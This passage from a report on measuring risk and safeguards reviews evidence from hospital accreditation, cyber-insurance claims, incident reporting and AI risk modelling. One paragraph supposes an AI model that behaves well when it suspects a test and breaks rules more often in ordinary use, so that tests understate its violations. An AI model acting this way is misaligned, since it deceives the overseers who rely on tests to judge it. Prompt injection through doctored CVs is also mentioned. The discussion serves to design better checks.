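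The 95% confidence interval for the difference in medical deaths ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant because Lam and colleagues had set a stricter threshold to allow for their four main comparisons. If accreditation caused a 0.4-point difference, it would prevent four deaths per 1,000 admissions. The study compares one kind of inspection with another, so it can't show what would happen without inspection.

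The state-inspected hospitals were also more often small and rural. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size and location, but this is less reliable when few hospitals in one group resemble those in the other. Pellegrini (2019) argues in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that studies should focus on the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. Pellegrini also reports that 135 of 170 articles with statistical results on accreditation or certification were favourable. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and favourable results may be easier to publish.

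A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found none, and no study reported overall harm. Some of the favourable studies found lower mortality at hospitals that followed the standards closely than at those that followed them poorly. A graded score may therefore be a better guide to outcomes than a certificate that nearly every large hospital holds.

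The choice of accreditor seems to make little difference to patient outcomes. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV. Of 24 outcomes, only the death rate from heart failure differed significantly (11.1% and 11.7%). With 24 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result.

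Gutiérrez and colleagues studied Mexico's public hospitals from 2000 to 2017. By the end of that period, 542 of the 962 hospitals had accreditation. In one of the study's two analyses, deaths at health ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation, although one measure of bloodstream infections improved. Gutiérrez and colleagues doubt that deaths rose because accredited hospitals started to receive sicker patients. Accreditation also gave state governments access to insurance funds, so they had a reason to seek it whether or not care improved.

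Lam and colleagues note that American hospital inspectors still focus largely on structures and processes, and less on whether patients do well. Certificates for AI management systems have a similar focus. The hospital evidence is too mixed for anyone to assume that such a certificate lowers harm by much.

### Which security controls go with fewer insurance claims

Cyber insurers know both which security controls their customers report and which customers later file claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023), matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the probability of a claim or notice among organisations without the control by the probability among those with it. A ratio of 2 means organisations without the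 control were twice as likely to file a claim or notice.

The last column below is a further calculation from those figures. If a share *q* of organisations lack a control with ratio *R*, and the control itself causes the whole difference, then universal adoption would prevent a share *q*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *q*(*R* − 1)) of events.

| Control | Ratio | Organisations that have it | Events prevented if all had it |
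|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Yearly practice phishing campaigns | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |
| Patching critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, so an organisation without it should probably start there. But only 4% of organisations lack it, so a regulator who wants fewer incidents overall might achieve more by promoting better management of administrator rights. The same data can support different weights for different users of a score.

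The ratios are also less reliable than they look. The hardening ratio depends on outcomes in a small and probably unusual group of organisations. Patching critical flaws quickly is more urgent than patching high-severity ones, yet it has the lower ratio. Perhaps organisations that fix even the less urgent flaws within a week are generally well run. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warns readers not to multiply the ratios.

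A yes-or-no question about multi-factor login would give the same score to a firm that requires it in one place and a firm that requires it everywhere. Marsh McLennan asked separately about three places, and the ratio was 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for critical data. A ratio below 1 means that organisations with the control had more events. Only organisations that required it in all three places did clearly better, with a ratio of 1.44.

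A study of individual Microsoft accounts, cited in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, found a much larger benefit, with multi-factor login cutting the risk of compromise by 99%. The review suggests that patchy adoption may explain much of the gap, or that Marsh McLennan's customers face more determined attackers. More generally, it concludes that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one.

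Newer data show a similar pattern. In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), Marsh McLennan reports that each 25-point increase in the share of computers with software to detect and respond to attacks goes with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. With hardly any extra effort, a scorer could ask what percentage of computers have this software instead of asking for a yes or no.

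### Why good safeguards can appear to cause attacks

The same 2025 analysis found that organisations that rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. A rehearsal mainly helps after an attacker has got in, so much of this difference may come from those organisations' other good habits. Marsh McLennan says planning encourages better security behaviour and stronger controls.

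The bias can also run the other way. In *SoK*, a review of research on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) explain why simple comparisons can link more security spending or software updates to more break-ins. Break-ins depend on the threat (who attacks, and how hard) and on exposure (how much there is to attack) as well as on security. Banks, for example, buy excellent defences because criminals target them. When researchers account for threat and exposure, security does help to explain who suffers a break-in, especially if they measure security with several indicators.

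Exposure can outweigh other factors in incident counts. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to isolate the effect of the precautions. From an official survey of Israeli firms, they studied the 993 that knew of a 2017 government security directive. In a simple comparison, firms with more precautions reported more incidents, partly because many firms improve their security after an attack.

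They then compared the 384 firms that had fully followed the directive with the 609 that had not. The directive came out well before the incidents in the survey, so firms that followed it had probably added their precautions beforehand.

| | Followed the directive fully | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average precautions, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Handled an incident in the past year | 42% | 49% |

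Dividing the difference in incidents by the difference in precautions (−7 / 1.1) gives a crude estimate that each extra precaution reduces incidents by about six percentage points. Gandal and colleagues used a fuller model that allowed for firm size, industry and internet use. They estimated that adopting a full set of six basic precautions lowers the riskiest firms' yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

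This method works only if following the directive affects incidents solely through the precautions on the list. Gandal and colleagues treat following it as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may well protect themselves in ways that the survey didn't cover. If so, the estimate is too high. The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if staff had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of firms with an incident reported any harm. Even in this unusually careful study, Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so their results can't be used to set the weights for a score.

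### What incident counts miss

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

reported incidents = real incidents × share detected × share of those reported

Suppose one firm has 30 incidents and detects 20% of them, while another has 10 and detects 90%. If both report everything they detect, the first reports six and the second, which is safer, reports nine. Planting harmless fake incidents would help correct this. If a firm's staff notice 45 of 50 planted incidents, its detection rate is about 90%, and a scorer can adjust the count. Rewarding firms for a low count without such a check gives them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

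Under-reporting also makes comparisons harder when it affects all firms equally. If firms report only half of their incidents, true rates of 2% and 1% appear as 1% and 0.5%, and the number of systems needed per group doubles to about 4,700.

Attackers also change their methods, so a good record can quickly become outdated. A filter may stop every hidden instruction that applicants used last year but miss the ones they invent this year. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. For the same reason, a mark in a compliance score could include the model version and test date.

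People and organisations may also behave better under inspection. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, studied 1,984 US hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. At major teaching hospitals, the figures were 5.93% and 6.41%. The inspections seem to have saved lives while they lasted, but the inspectors saw slightly better care than usual.

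AI models could create a similar problem, and Stelling and colleagues warn that models might conceal dangerous abilities. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in half of the test scenarios and follows the rules in all of those, but breaks a rule in 6% of the rest. The test would show a violation rate of 3%, but the rate in ordinary use, where the model suspects nothing, would be 6%. Monitoring a sample of ordinary use would be a useful check.

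### AI incident reports in late 2026

Reporting duties for AI incidents are still new or have yet to start. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. But the main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty is unlikely to produce much data before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty under Article 55 since August 2025. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of such models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state.

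These duties cover severe events, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure. A provider probably wouldn't have to report that a doctored CV had caused its ranking model to misrank applicants. The reports also go to authorities, so outside scorers may see only summaries.

Public databases cover a wider range of events but depend largely on what journalists notice. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 cases from the AI Incident Database, reported between May and November 2025, into nine categories. Misuse accounts for 81 cases, unreliable outputs for 36 and attacks through suppliers for seven. The other six categories, which include poisoning, adversarial attacks and privacy, account for the remaining nine. Huwyler suggests that the counts for bias and drift (a gradual loss of accuracy) are low because companies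 never disclose these internal failures. Cases of poisoned data probably go undisclosed too.

All 133 cases fitted the categories. Huwyler presents this as evidence that the taxonomy is complete, but broad categories make such a fit easy. "Misuse" covers fake videos and disinformation as well as prompt injection, the technique behind hidden instructions in CVs. A scorer who used these counts to set weights would learn almost nothing about three of the four attacks in Article 15(5), and the fourth is counted together with fake videos.

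Incident reports would be more useful if they included the risk route, the safeguard that failed and the number of people who used the system. Companies' public documents rarely link safeguards to risks, so reporting rules would have to require this information.

### Estimating risk from judgement and simulation

When incidents are too rare to count, analysts can build a model of how harm would come about and ask experts to estimate each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks that use AI. It defines a set of attack scenarios and estimates the risk of each without AI. It then uses AI models' results on hacking tests, such as Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate how far AI changes each factor in a scenario. Human experts and language models supply estimates. A Bayesian network, which represents how the factors depend on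 one another, combines these estimates into a range of possible harm.

The main advantage is that critics can challenge each assumption separately. The weakest step is inferring real-world risk from a test score. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, experts still have to judge how much that raises a criminal's chance of success, and they may all be wrong in the same direction. Using several language models as estimators may help less than it seems to, since AI judges tend to make the same errors.

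Analysts can correct some of these judgements as evidence comes in. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a degree of belief and update it with data. Suppose an expert thinks a filter misses 10% of doctored CVs and gives that guess as much weight as ten trials with one miss. Testers then submit 100 doctored CVs, and the filter misses two. The updated estimate is (1 + 2) / (10 + 100), or 2.7%. The expert's guess matters less with every test. Disasters that have never happened provide no such data, so estimates of their risk remain mostly opinion.

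### How wrong the estimates for X and Y could be

A rough estimate can still be good enough for a particular decision. The comparison of the invented medical systems X and Y depends heavily on one figure, the loss of 160 (in thousands of euros a year) from confidentiality attacks without a safeguard. Call it *L*. X has no confidentiality protection, and Y has no screening for poisoned data, so their residual losses are

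X = 4 + *L*

Y = 13 + 0.1*L*

These are equal when *L* is 10. Below that, Y is the more dangerous system.

| Confidentiality loss *L* | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 160 | 164 | 29 |

The estimate of 160 would have to be 16 times too high before the order changed. Suppose an expert puts the median of *L* at 160, with a 90% chance that *L* is between 16 and 1,600. If the logarithm of *L* is normally distributed, the chance that *L* is below 10 is about 2%. If the loss from data poisoning is just as uncertain around its estimate of 10, and independent of *L*, the chance that Y is the worse system rises to about 8%.

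A buyer choosing between the two systems could therefore prefer Y with some confidence, but an insurer could not rely on the same estimate to price X. When only *L* is uncertain, the small chance of an enormous leak raises the average value of *L* to about 430, and X's expected loss to more than two and a half times the original figure. The insurer would have good reason to pay for a confidentiality test and a count of the records at stake before quoting.
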